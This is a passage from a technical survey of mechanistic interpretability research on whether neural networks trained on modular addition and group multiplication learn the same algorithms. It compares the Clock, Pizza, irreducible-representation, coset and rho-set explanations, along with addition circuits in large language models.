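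- **Independent phases.** If φ₁ and φ₂ are unrelated, it takes four numbers: the separate circle positions of a and b. Two independent angles make a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Clock would give a third shape, a ring with an empty middle, because it places all pairs with the same sum at one point on the rim. Simple neurons can't produce a ring because they contain no products. This follows from their definition, so the theorem alone isn't evidence against Clock, and any such evidence has to come from real networks.

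Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Model B, the network that Zhong and colleagues published as their example of Clock, and examined its neurons of frequency 21. Two principal components accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the preactivations, and the points filled a disc almost identical to the one from Model A, the Pizza network. The neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, a dependence on distance that was supposed to distinguish Pizza from Clock.

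To see whether this was typical, the team examined its 703 networks of each architecture. The architectures were the two types of transformer and two designs without attention: MLP-Add, which adds the two embeddings, and MLP-Concat, which places them side by side. (Two appendices give 703 as the number for each architecture, though the main text reads as if it were the total.) For every neuron, the team recorded the input pair that activated it most and the center of mass of its activity. A neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b.

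They compared the resulting distributions by maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge:

| Architectures compared | Peak activity | Center of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Add | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Trainable attention and MLP-Add | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.199 | 0.213 |
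| Trainable attention and MLP-Concat | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 0.261 |

(A figure caption in the paper gives slightly lower values for the first row, 0.024 and 0.018.) The two types of transformer are closer to each other than to anything else. The difference between them is statistically significant, but with 20,000 points sampled from each distribution even a trivial difference would be, so its size is more informative.

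The peak of a neuron's activity gives it a pair of phases even if it is not a simple neuron, so this comparison assumes the model without testing it. A separate topological test does not need that assumption. Betti numbers count the separate pieces of a shape, its loops and its enclosed hollows. They are 1, 0, 0 for a disc; 1, 1, 0 for a ring; and 1, 2, 1 for a torus. The team computed them for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both types of transformer mostly had discs, while MLP-Concat had tori. In later layers all of them moved toward a ring, which is the shape of the answers. Some discs appeared even in the logits, but the ones the team checked by hand were rings with a hole too small for the method to detect.

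The Betti numbers are good evidence against the original account of trainable attention. If these transformers usually ran Clock, their first layers should show rings, and the large hole in a Clock ring would be hard to miss.

### Where the networks still differ

Model A and Model B have matching discs but behave differently. When Zhong and colleagues reduced both to a few circles, Model A failed at particular distances between a and b and Model B did not. This may be partly because the disc does not fully describe Model B. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some first-layer neurons in networks with trainable attention combine a simple wave with a second-order one. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity that does a little of the multiplying. Some of what Nanda and colleagues called Clock is therefore present, but it plays a minor part.

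The two older measures still separate the transformers on average. For gradient symmetricity, the maximum mean discrepancy between constant and trainable attention is 0.78. The paper's table labels this a "very strong difference", but its text calls the distance small. The paper also concludes that both types of transformer are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with its main claim that their first layers form the vector-addition disc. The measures may disagree because a neuron's peak shows how it combines a and b, whereas gradient symmetricity also depends on how a small change in an embedding shifts the attention pattern, which cannot happen when attention is constant.

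MLP-Concat is harder to fit into the unification. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that adding the two circle positions flattens the torus into a disc. They therefore treat the torus and disc as members of one family and suggest that universality may mean learning either a shared shape or a projection of it. But flattening loses information. On an ordinary clock face, a disc cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 because both pairs have their midpoint at the center, whereas a torus represents them as separate points.

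The loss shows up in the logits. With equal phases, the preactivation can be rewritten as

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ)

This is twice the Pizza midpoint measured along one direction, and the first factor shrinks when a and b are far apart. Averaged over many neurons with evenly spread phases, the contribution to the logits is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), the Pizza formula. With independent phases, the same averaging removes the dependence on distance and leaves cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock formula. So simple neurons can produce either kind of logit, depending on their phase alignment. This fits the finding that MLP-Add and MLP-Concat lie at opposite ends of the older measures. The two formulas still describe a real difference between networks, but not the difference in mechanism that the names Clock and Pizza suggested, and intermediate cases are possible.

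It is also unclear whether the unification covers the many networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside because their embeddings weren't circular. McCracken and colleagues say they have solved this problem. In one network trained on addition modulo 91, they found that plotting two principal components of the same frequency gives a circle, while plotting components of different frequencies gives a more complicated looping curve. This explains why some plots aren't circular. But Zhong and colleagues tested whether each component was close to a single wave, and components like these could pass that test. The networks that failed may have had messier components, which this one example does not explain.

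Even the wave shape varies. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with one-hot inputs modulo 97 and found, consistently across 15 seeds, that the input weights followed square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, instead of smooth ones. In neurons with a clear frequency, the output phase was still almost exactly the sum of the two input phases. Swaroop also built networks by hand and found that square input waves were slightly more accurate than smooth ones when the neurons were ReLUs. With 128 neurons, the square-wave networks answered 79.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74.8% for the smooth-wave networks.

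These networks don't match the simple neuron model as McCracken and colleagues wrote it, but they keep its most important feature. They also fit the definition of an approximate coset rather well, since a square wave gives the same weight to every number in a run of neighbors.

### A discovery or a coarser description?

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem fits so many networks partly because its terms are loosely defined. An approximate coset can extend any number of steps in either direction, up to the whole circle. The proof that neurons activate on approximate cosets is short because every sinusoidal function does so, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. Once someone has shown that the neurons' activations are sinusoidal, calling their active regions approximate cosets adds useful vocabulary but no further evidence.

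The treatment of exact cosets has a similar problem, because the paper counts two contrasting results as strong evidence for the theory. Networks of every architecture preferred frequencies that give exact cosets modulo 66, but MLPs showed no such preference modulo 91 over 100,000 seeds. The paper counts the second result as support because it suggests that networks treat exact and approximate cosets alike. Both results may be compatible with the theory, but the theory cannot have predicted either one if both count in its favor.

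McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, an algorithm that explores a network of points level by level and that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison works well for networks with constant and trainable attention if both have mostly simple neurons with nearly equal phases. It works less well for the disc and the torus, which keep different information about the inputs and give different margins on the same sums.

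The narrower claims are much easier to test, and some of them predicted the results better than the two-algorithm account did. If trainable attention usually led to Clock, we would expect rings in the first layer, but the networks mostly have discs. We would also have no particular reason to expect the two types of transformer to need nearly the same number of frequencies, or their scores on the older measures to overlap as much as they do. Zhong and colleagues therefore probably overstated the difference between their two main networks.

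The reanalyses show that the supposed Clock networks mostly begin with Pizza-like neurons, which weakens the best-known example in the argument from divergence. They also give a coarser description under which nearly all solutions to the task count as one algorithm. This description gives some support to weak universality but none to the strong form, because networks that differ only in their seed still learn different frequencies.

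Researchers have not settled whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm. In its review of earlier work, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of how a transformer learns modular multiplication, cites Zhong and colleagues as having demonstrated that multiple algorithms can solve the same task. The same review credits the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem with unifying all known addition algorithms.

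### Addition inside language models

Large language models can also add numbers, although they aren't trained only for that task. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Tegmark also co-wrote the Clock and Pizza paper, and this study appeared before both reanalyses.

In all three models, the internal state for a number resembled a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during a run to see the effect. They changed the first number in a sum, then inserted a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted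 the original number's full internal state and 6.13 when they inserted a fit by principal components.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They concluded that all three models use Clock.

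That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A helix for a + b is the result of the calculation, and Pizza also ends with waves in a + b. The two algorithms differ in how the model computes that result, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate. They suggest trigonometric identities as a hypothesis and allow that Clock may be one of several methods working in parallel. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that such parallel methods are normal in language models, whose outputs come from many mechanisms of uneven reliability. If they are right, a language model may not use a single algorithm for addition.

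*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) got closer to the missing step by testing Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and only later converts 14 to February. Although language models represent the months on a circle, the model doesn't add modulo 12 by rotating around it. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays and hours.

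The main evidence comes from patching. When the team moved the relevant part of the model's state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Moving the state from the August question into an addition prompt tended to produce 14. Even when the model had answered the month question wrong, this patch produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the error came in converting the sum to a month.

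Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on its own circle. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifts probability toward neighboring numbers of the wrong parity.

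Llama's MLP neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two totals. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, on the questions about months, weekdays and hours, one total responds to the starting point, a, and the other to the number of steps, b. Their product resembles the multiplication in Clock more than the averaging in Pizza. But this multiplication happens in the MLP rather than in attention, and in ordinary addition both totals respond to both numbers. So the circuit does not closely match either original algorithm.

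The model's method has more in common with the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Whether a sum is odd or even, together with its remainder on division by 5, determines its last digit, which is the exact theorem for 10 = 2 × 5. The larger periods of 10, 20, 50 and 100 do not fit that pattern because they share many factors, and the extra circles seem to make the answer more precise instead of each supplying a separate part of it. Like the small networks, the model combines evidence from several circles to single out one number. Clock and Pizza both do this too, so the similarity does not help to decide whether they are one algorithm or two.

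The unused circle of months is a reason for caution about the geometric argument. Llama has this circle at the word for the month, but the team could not find it at the position and layer where the addition happens. A shape in a network's activations may play no part in a given calculation, so two networks with matching discs may use them differently.

The periods are relevant to Premise 1, the assumption that a task fixes its features. In modular addition with a prime modulus, no frequency has an advantage. But base 10 makes periods such as 2, 5 and 10 useful for written numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found these periods in all three models they studied. Where the data favors particular features, independently trained networks should be more likely to learn the same ones.

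## Group multiplication: a shared method with different parts

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks based on groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set. When three or more elements are combined in a given order, the placement of brackets must not change the result. One element, the identity, must leave every other unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 11 form a group under addition modulo 12, with 0 as the identity and 7 as the inverse of 5. Mathematicians often write the combination of a and b as ab and call it multiplication, whatever the rule is.

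The six ways to rearrange three objects form another group, called S3. One leaves everything in place, three swap two of the objects, and two move all three in a cycle. Order matters here, unlike in addition. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB.

Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on multiplication in seven groups. Given two elements a and b, a network has to pick their product ab from all the elements of the group. Some of these groups test universality harder than addition modulo a prime does, because their possible features are unlike one another and a network could have a reason to prefer one. In addition modulo a prime, no frequency has an advantage.

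### Elements as matrices

A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that the matrix for ab is the matrix for a times the matrix for b. If the three objects that S3 rearranges are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement moves the triangle onto itself. The cycles are rotations by 120° and 240°, the swaps are reflections, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes each of them.

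S3 also has a representation by 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates. Part of this representation does nothing, because shuffling three numbers never changes their total. Splitting off that part leaves the 2 × 2 triangle matrices, which are called an irreducible representation, or irrep, because they cannot be split any further.

Every finite group has a fixed, complete list of irreps. S3 has two irreps besides the triangle matrices. The trivial irrep assigns the number 1 to every element, so it carries no information. The sign irrep assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. For addition modulo a prime, every irrep except the trivial one is a circle of some frequency, on which the number a becomes a rotation by wa. Each frequency in the modular-addition networks therefore corresponds to an irrep.

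An element's character is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on the main diagonal. The identity has the largest character, equal to the dimension of the irrep. A rotation of the plane by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, and a reflection has trace 0.

### Scoring candidates by the trace

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose works for any finite group:

1. Use the embeddings to turn a and b into their matrices in some irrep.
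2. Multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix for ab.
3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of c, and use the trace as the logit.

When c is the right answer, its inverse cancels ab, so the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace in the irrep. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock logit, so Clock is this algorithm applied to modular addition.

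Suppose a and b are two different swaps in S3. Their matrices are reflections in lines 60° apart, and the product of two such reflections is a rotation by 120°. Step 3 compares this rotation with all six candidates:

| Candidate c | Two-dimensional irrep | Sign irrep | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The other two candidates with the same sign | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| The three candidates with the opposite sign | 0 | −1 | −1 |

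The two-dimensional irrep is enough to identify the right answer. The sign irrep alone gives three candidates the same top score, but adding it to the two-dimensional irrep increases the right answer's lead over the next-highest candidate from 2 to 3.

### The network for five objects

The main network in the study multiplies permutations of five objects. This group, S5, has 120 elements and so 14,400 ordered pairs. The team trained the network on 40% of them. The network has no attention. It embeds a and b, passes both through 128 ReLU neurons and produces 120 logits. S5 has six nontrivial irreps: the sign irrep, the four-dimensional "standard" irrep (the five-object version of the triangle matrices), the standard irrep multiplied by the sign, two five-dimensional irreps and one six-dimensional irrep.

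The trained network used only the sign and standard irreps. A weighted sum of their two characters accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that sum lowered the test loss by 70%. (The paper also reports that removing the remaining 15% left the loss unchanged, apparently in the same test. Either way, the rest of the logits did not help.) The embeddings could have spanned 120 dimensions but occupied only 17, one for the sign irrep and 16 for the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices. The neurons were also divided by irrep, with 119 for the standard, seven for the sign, and two that were never active.

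The sign neurons show how ReLUs can multiply. The sign of each input is 1 or −1. Some neurons are active only when the two signs agree, and others only when they differ. The output weights make the first group raise the scores of even candidates and the second group lower them. This gives the exact product of the signs.

The evidence for multiplication in the standard neurons is less direct. Only 11.3% of the variance in their activations matched the matrix for ab, while about 77% matched the separate matrices for a and b, and 12% matched none of them. Only the ab part mattered for performance, since removing the rest did not change the loss. However, researchers have since disputed whether such networks multiply matrices at all.

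Removing the standard irrep's matrix for ab from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the sign irrep's part raised the loss only to 0.0009. As in the S3 example, one irrep determines the answer and the sign irrep increases the probability the network assigns to it.

### Which irreps the networks learned

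Chughtai and colleagues then trained an MLP like the main network and a one-layer transformer on each of the seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. Two of the groups are dihedral, which means that they consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. The published lists of irreps give these ranges across the four seeds:

| Group | Non-trivial irreps available | Used by MLPs | Used by transformers |
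|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 |
| Addition modulo 118 | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 |
| Symmetries of a 59-sided polygon | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 |
| Symmetries of a 61-sided polygon | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 |
| Permutations of five objects | 6 | 2–4 | 2 |
| Permutations of six objects | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Even permutations of five objects | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 |

To the team's surprise, the transformers used fewer irreps than the MLPs despite having more parameters. Two of the transformers did not really solve their task. One used nine irreps and had a test loss of 0.065, and the other, on the even permutations, used three and had a test loss of 0.195. No other network's test loss exceeded 0.0001. The other transformers used at most five irreps.

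The MLP counts for addition probably overstate how many irreps each network learned independently. The team counted an irrep as used if the correlation between its character and the logits was above 0.005, a low threshold. One MLP for addition modulo 118 learned the frequencies 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, and then 2, 20, 24, 28, 44 and 56. The second six are exactly the doubles of the first six if frequencies that describe the same circle count as one (twice 31 is 62, which is equivalent to 56). Applying a ReLU to a wave produces some of the wave at twice the frequency, so the second six may largely be by-products of the first six.

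For S5, the team trained 50 MLPs that differed only in their random seed. Most of them learned the sign and standard irreps. The standard-sign irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, at about equal rates, and no network learned the six-dimensional one. Networks most often learned two irreps, but some learned more.

The order of learning varied too. On S5, networks consistently learned the sign irrep early, around epoch 250 in the main network, while the standard irrep took about 50,000 epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn irreps in order of dimension, and the 50 runs tended to follow that order. But one MLP for the even permutations learned a five-dimensional irrep first, and two MLPs for the 61-sided polygon learned six or seven two-dimensional irreps before the one-dimensional sign. A few narrow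 S5 networks dropped the sign irrep late in training, apparently to free capacity for a larger one.

The clearest divergence is among the transformers. On S5, two of the four used the sign and standard irreps, and the other two used the sign and standard-sign irreps. All four had a test loss below 0.0000003, which means they answered every test pair correctly, because a single wrong answer would add at least 0.69 to the total. On the even permutations, two transformers used only the two three-dimensional irreps and another used only the four-dimensional one, yet all three gave the same answers.

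Renaming the group's elements cannot explain these differences, although it explained the different frequencies in modular addition. Renaming never changes an irrep's dimension, so it cannot turn a three-dimensional irrep into a four-dimensional one. In S5, it also cannot turn the standard irrep into the standard-sign irrep. Because the seed determined which of these different features a network learned, this result supports Premise 2, the claim that some equally good networks do not share their features, more strongly than anything in modular addition.

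Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak universality and count against the strong form. In their view, all the networks used the same algorithm, but which irreps they learned, how many, and in what order were partly arbitrary. An analysis of the main S5 network alone would have found two of the six possible circuits.

The evidence that the networks share an algorithm is weaker than the evidence that their irreps vary. In the cyclic groups (the two addition tasks), characters accounted for 93% to 99% of the variance in the logits. In the other groups, they accounted for 34.5% to 84.8% among networks that solved the task, so the main network is close to a best case. The team attributes the shortfall to ReLUs, which can only approximate matrix multiplication and leave other terms behind. That is plausible, and the embeddings fit the account much better, with irreps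 explaining over 90% of their variance in every group. However, networks with the same embeddings could still use them in different ways.

"Arbitrary" also needs some qualification, because none of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional irrep of S5. Some should have if the choice were left to chance alone. The task and the training method evidently determine how likely each irrep is to be learned, and the random seed determines which ones a given network learns.

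### How much the mathematics guarantees

Finding irreps in trained networks is weak evidence that the networks share a method. The entries of a group's irreps form a complete set of directions, so any list of numbers attached to the group's elements, including random weights, is a mixture of them. Before training, the six-dimensional irrep already accounts for about 30% of an S5 network's embedding because it takes up 36 of the 120 directions. The stronger evidence is that training leaves only a few irreps and that each neuron uses just one.

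The task does not require that result. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, describe a network that multiplies correctly in any group by looking up the answer. It has two neurons for each pair of inputs, and its weights are spread evenly over all the irreps. For S5 it would need 28,800 neurons. A network with 128 neurons is too small for this, so the shared method may be partly due to limited size, as well as to a general tendency of training.

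The complete list of irreps also limits how far the result generalizes to other tasks. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a "periodic table" of features may exist for real tasks even if each network uses only part of it. Mathematicians knew the irreps of these groups long before anyone trained a network. No one has such a list for photographs or language, and the group experiments give no reason to expect one.

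### What an ideal network would use

Morwani and colleagues explain why training favors irreps in terms of the margin, which is the right answer's lead over its closest rival on the pair of inputs where that lead is smallest. Because larger weights inflate every logit, they compare networks with the same total weight size. An earlier theorem connects the margin to training by showing that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks toward zero, the margin of the best possible solution approaches the largest possible value.

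For one family of networks they could work out that solution exactly. These networks have one hidden layer, no embedding and neurons that square their total instead of applying a ReLU. In groups that meet a condition on their characters, including S3, S4 and S5, every maximum-margin solution has two properties:

- Each neuron works with a single non-trivial irrep.
- Every non-trivial irrep appears in at least one neuron.

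Leaving out irreps can make some wrong answers score closer to the right one than others. In the S3 example, counting the two-dimensional scores twice and adding the sign scores gives the right answer 5 and all five wrong answers −1. Weighting each irrep by its dimension also works in S5, where the right answer scores 119 and every wrong answer scores −1, but only if all six irreps are included. With the sign and standard irreps alone, equally weighted, the right answer scores 5 and the wrong ones range from −2 to 2.

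Morwani and colleagues trained networks of this family on S3, S4 and S5, and the margins approached the predicted maximum. Each neuron came to use a single irrep, and more neurons used the larger irreps. In these conditions, the task determines which irreps a network uses, much as strong universality requires. The prediction is weaker for general groups, because the ideal solution may use only a subset of the irreps.

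The ideal S5 solution includes the six-dimensional irrep that none of the 50 networks learned. Several differences in set-up could explain this, including width. The theorem assumes at least 1,190 neurons for S5, and the construction behind it uses 432 for the six-dimensional irrep alone, while the 50 networks had 128 each. Chughtai and colleagues tried widths from 32 to 256 and saw no clear effect on which irreps appeared, but all of these widths are far below the theorem's minimum. Width cannot be the whole explanation, since the transformers had 512 neurons and used fewer irreps than the MLPs.

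The embedding is another possible explanation. Chughtai and colleagues note that passing the inputs through an embedding and then a linear layer favors solutions that occupy few dimensions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* gives this some support, since a trainable embedding sharply reduced the number of frequencies in its one-hidden-layer networks. The theorem also uses an unusual measure of weight size and assumes training on every pair, while ordinary runs use standard weight decay and hold some pairs back.

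Finally, the theorem describes the best solution, not how training approaches it. A network with a loss of 0.000002 has little to gain from learning another irrep, though some runs do add one late. In one S5 run, the loss fell, leveled off while the network learned a five-dimensional irrep around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

### Lotteries and learning order

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze how a similar network with squaring neurons learns the full multiplication table of any finite group. They prove that, from random starting weights, each neuron ends up with a single irrep with probability 1. The proof applies to an approximation of the loss that holds while the logits are small. They also trained a network on a group of 21 elements with one- and three-dimensional irreps, and its neurons separated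 as the theorem predicts.

Training in this model is deterministic, so the starting weights determine which irrep each neuron learns. He and colleagues compare the process to a lottery. For groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, they prove that a neuron ends up with the irrep that has the largest share of its starting weights, provided that those weights already have the right phases. On S4, the group of permutations of four objects, more neurons learned high-dimensional irreps than low-dimensional ones. He and colleagues attribute this to larger irreps taking up more directions and so tending to start with a larger share.

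The 50 S5 networks do not fit that explanation. The six-dimensional irrep had the largest starting share but was never learned first, while the sign irrep started with less than 1% and was usually among the first learned. Those networks used ReLUs, embeddings and strong weight decay, any of which could outweigh the effect of a larger starting share.

If each neuron learns an irrep at random, a wide network will probably contain every irrep. Two seeds will then differ mainly in which neuron holds which irrep, a difference as trivial as reordering the neurons in a layer. He et al. prove full coverage only for certain commutative groups, with every irrep equally likely. But their result and the margin theorem both suggest that the variation between seeds on S5 may be limited to networks that keep only a few irreps, and could disappear in much wider ones.

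Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, go further and claim to establish a form of strong universality. Their networks multiply a sequence of k elements, start from almost zero weights and learn one irrep at a time. If the inputs are one-hot, an irrep's priority depends on its dimension d. For irreps that need only real numbers, as all those of S5 do, it is

1 / d<sup>(k − 1)/2</sup>

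Smaller irreps therefore come first. With two inputs, the priorities of a four-dimensional and a six-dimensional irrep are close, at 0.50 and 0.41. With five inputs, they are 0.063 and 0.028, so the first is more than twice the second. Marchetti and colleagues argue that the small difference with two inputs is why the earlier study, which used only two, found no strict order.

This is universality of order, and it holds only under certain conditions. These networks learn to reproduce the encoding of the answer exactly, so a perfect network needs every irrep in that encoding. The S5 networks only had to give the right answer the highest logit, so they could stop after learning two irreps. The theory also assumes that no two irreps have the same priority. An uneven encoding of the elements can guarantee this by making some irreps more prominent than others, so that the data determines the order.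 The S5 networks had one-hot inputs, which give the standard and standard-sign irreps the same priority, so the formula does not determine the choice between them.

Features can also be concepts that people already have about a group. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) examines whether researchers can recover such concepts, including the set of even permutations, from networks trained only to multiply. In the networks of Chughtai and colleagues, the sign irrep distinguishes even permutations from odd ones. All eight S5 networks in the seven-group comparison learned it. One transformer multiplied permutations of six objects using a single five-dimensional irrep and no sign irrep, so its algorithm did not represent the distinction between even and odd separately.

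## One network, rival explanations: irreps, cosets and identifiability

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their group networks share one algorithm but differ in which irreps they use. That conclusion depends on their explanation of how the networks work. A second team trained the same kind of network on the same task and explained it differently, concluding that the networks hardly multiply matrices. A reported difference can therefore come from either the networks or the explanations, and anyone arguing from divergence needs a way to tell which.

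### Ruling out answers with cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the earlier study's MLP design to train 128 networks on the permutations of five objects (S5) and 100 on the permutations of six (S6). They concluded that the networks find the right answer by using cosets to rule out wrong ones.

A subgroup is a set of elements inside a group that is itself a group. In S3, leaving ABC as it is and swapping the first two places form a subgroup, because no combination of the two moves the third letter. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a coset. Here the cosets sort the six arrangements by their third letter: ABC with BAC, ACB with CAB, and BCA with CBA. Because order matters in S3, combining on the other side gives different cosets, which sort the arrangements by the position of C: ABC with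 BAC, ACB with BCA, and CAB with CBA.

A typical neuron in an S5 network tests one fact about the combined permutation, for example whether it moves the object in position 5 to position 1. The first permutation moves that object to some position k. The second fills position 1 with the object from some position m. The combination moves the object from 5 to 1 exactly when k and m are equal. The neuron adds one number for k and one for m:

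| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number added for m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only when k = m. If the total is positive, the neuron is active and raises the logits of all candidates that do not move the object from 5 to 1. If the total is negative, the neuron is inactive, so the network needs other neurons, such as one with all the signs reversed, to cover those cases. Ruling out the false combinations among the 25 possible pairs of starting and final position leaves a single permutation.

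To find such neurons, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one whose cosets best matched each neuron's input values. For most neurons, the values were almost constant within each coset. The neurons that fitted less well were often dispensable. When the team used a strict cutoff to remove them, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and the median accuracy was still 100%, although many networks failed.

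Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. They could also explain the best evidence for the irrep algorithm, the correlation between logits and traces. In the standard irrep of S5, the trace of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. So a candidate's trace score is one less than the number of objects that it and the right answer move to the same position. A network that counts the cosets a candidate shares with the right answer gets the same number without multiplying matrices.

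The choice of explanation affects how many differences we count between networks. Some neurons followed the cosets of a ten-element subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, and used one of two irreps depending on the run. Under the irrep account, these are two circuits, but Stander and colleagues count them as one because they consider the circuits' behavior identical.

### Vectors that an irrep permutes

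In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied the same task and found a structure that connects the two accounts. The 2 × 2 matrices of S3 permute the corners of an equilateral triangle. When an irrep permutes a set of vectors in this way, Wu and colleagues call the set a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. They found ρ-sets in the weights of trained networks, including the corners of a tetrahedron in a network for the permutations of four objects. For the standard irrep of S5, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

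A neuron built from a ρ-set uses only one irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also constant on cosets, because the group elements that move one chosen corner to another form a coset. Wu and colleagues prove that, conversely, if a neuron's response to an input has both properties, it comes from a ρ-set, though neither property is enough alone.

Each neuron in a ρ-set circuit has a pair of corners, b and b′, and all the neurons share a direction a. If ρ(x) is the matrix for x, then for the product xy, in which y acts first, the preactivation is

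a · ρ(x)<sup>−1</sup>b − a · ρ(y)b′

and the weight on the logit of a candidate z is −b · ρ(z)b′. The first term depends on which corner x moves to b, and the second on where y moves b′. If they are the same corner, the terms cancel and xy moves b′ to b. This is the coset neuron again, and the numbers from 4 to −4 in the table above are the positions of the five corners along a. The weight is lowest for candidates that move b′ to b, so an active neuron counts against them.

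For S3, suppose the corners lie at 1, 0 and −1 along a. Adding up the nine neurons, one for each pair of corners, gives these logits:

| Candidate | Trace score | ρ-set score |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2 | 2 |
| The other two with the same sign | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| The three with the opposite sign | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |

Both algorithms give the correct answer the highest score, and the trace scores account for 80% of the variance in the ρ-set scores. One would therefore expect a strong correlation with traces from either algorithm. The remaining 20% may help explain why traces never accounted for all of the variance in the networks Chughtai and colleagues trained.

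The new account may also help explain why networks learn some irreps more often than others. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in its ρ-set, so its size is the square of the number of vectors. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep of S5, ten for the standard-sign irrep and 20 for the six-dimensional one, so their complete circuits need 25, 100 and 400 neurons. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why the standard irrep is more common than the standard-sign irrep, although both have four dimensions. It may also be why none of the earlier study's 50 networks learned the six-dimensional irrep. But size cannot be a strict limit, because some networks with only 128 neurons learned a five-dimensional irrep whose complete circuit would need 144.

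### Turning an explanation into a proof

Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions, deliberate changes to a network whose effects the account predicts. Wu and colleagues repeated these on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group has no subgroups apart from the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot use exact cosets. The interventions had similar effects all the same:

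| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace each ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

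Stander and colleagues found the absolute-value result especially informative because it lowered the loss, which the irrep algorithm did not predict. But the loss also fell in the addition networks. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results are weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues therefore used a different test, the compact proof. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shortcut:

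1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
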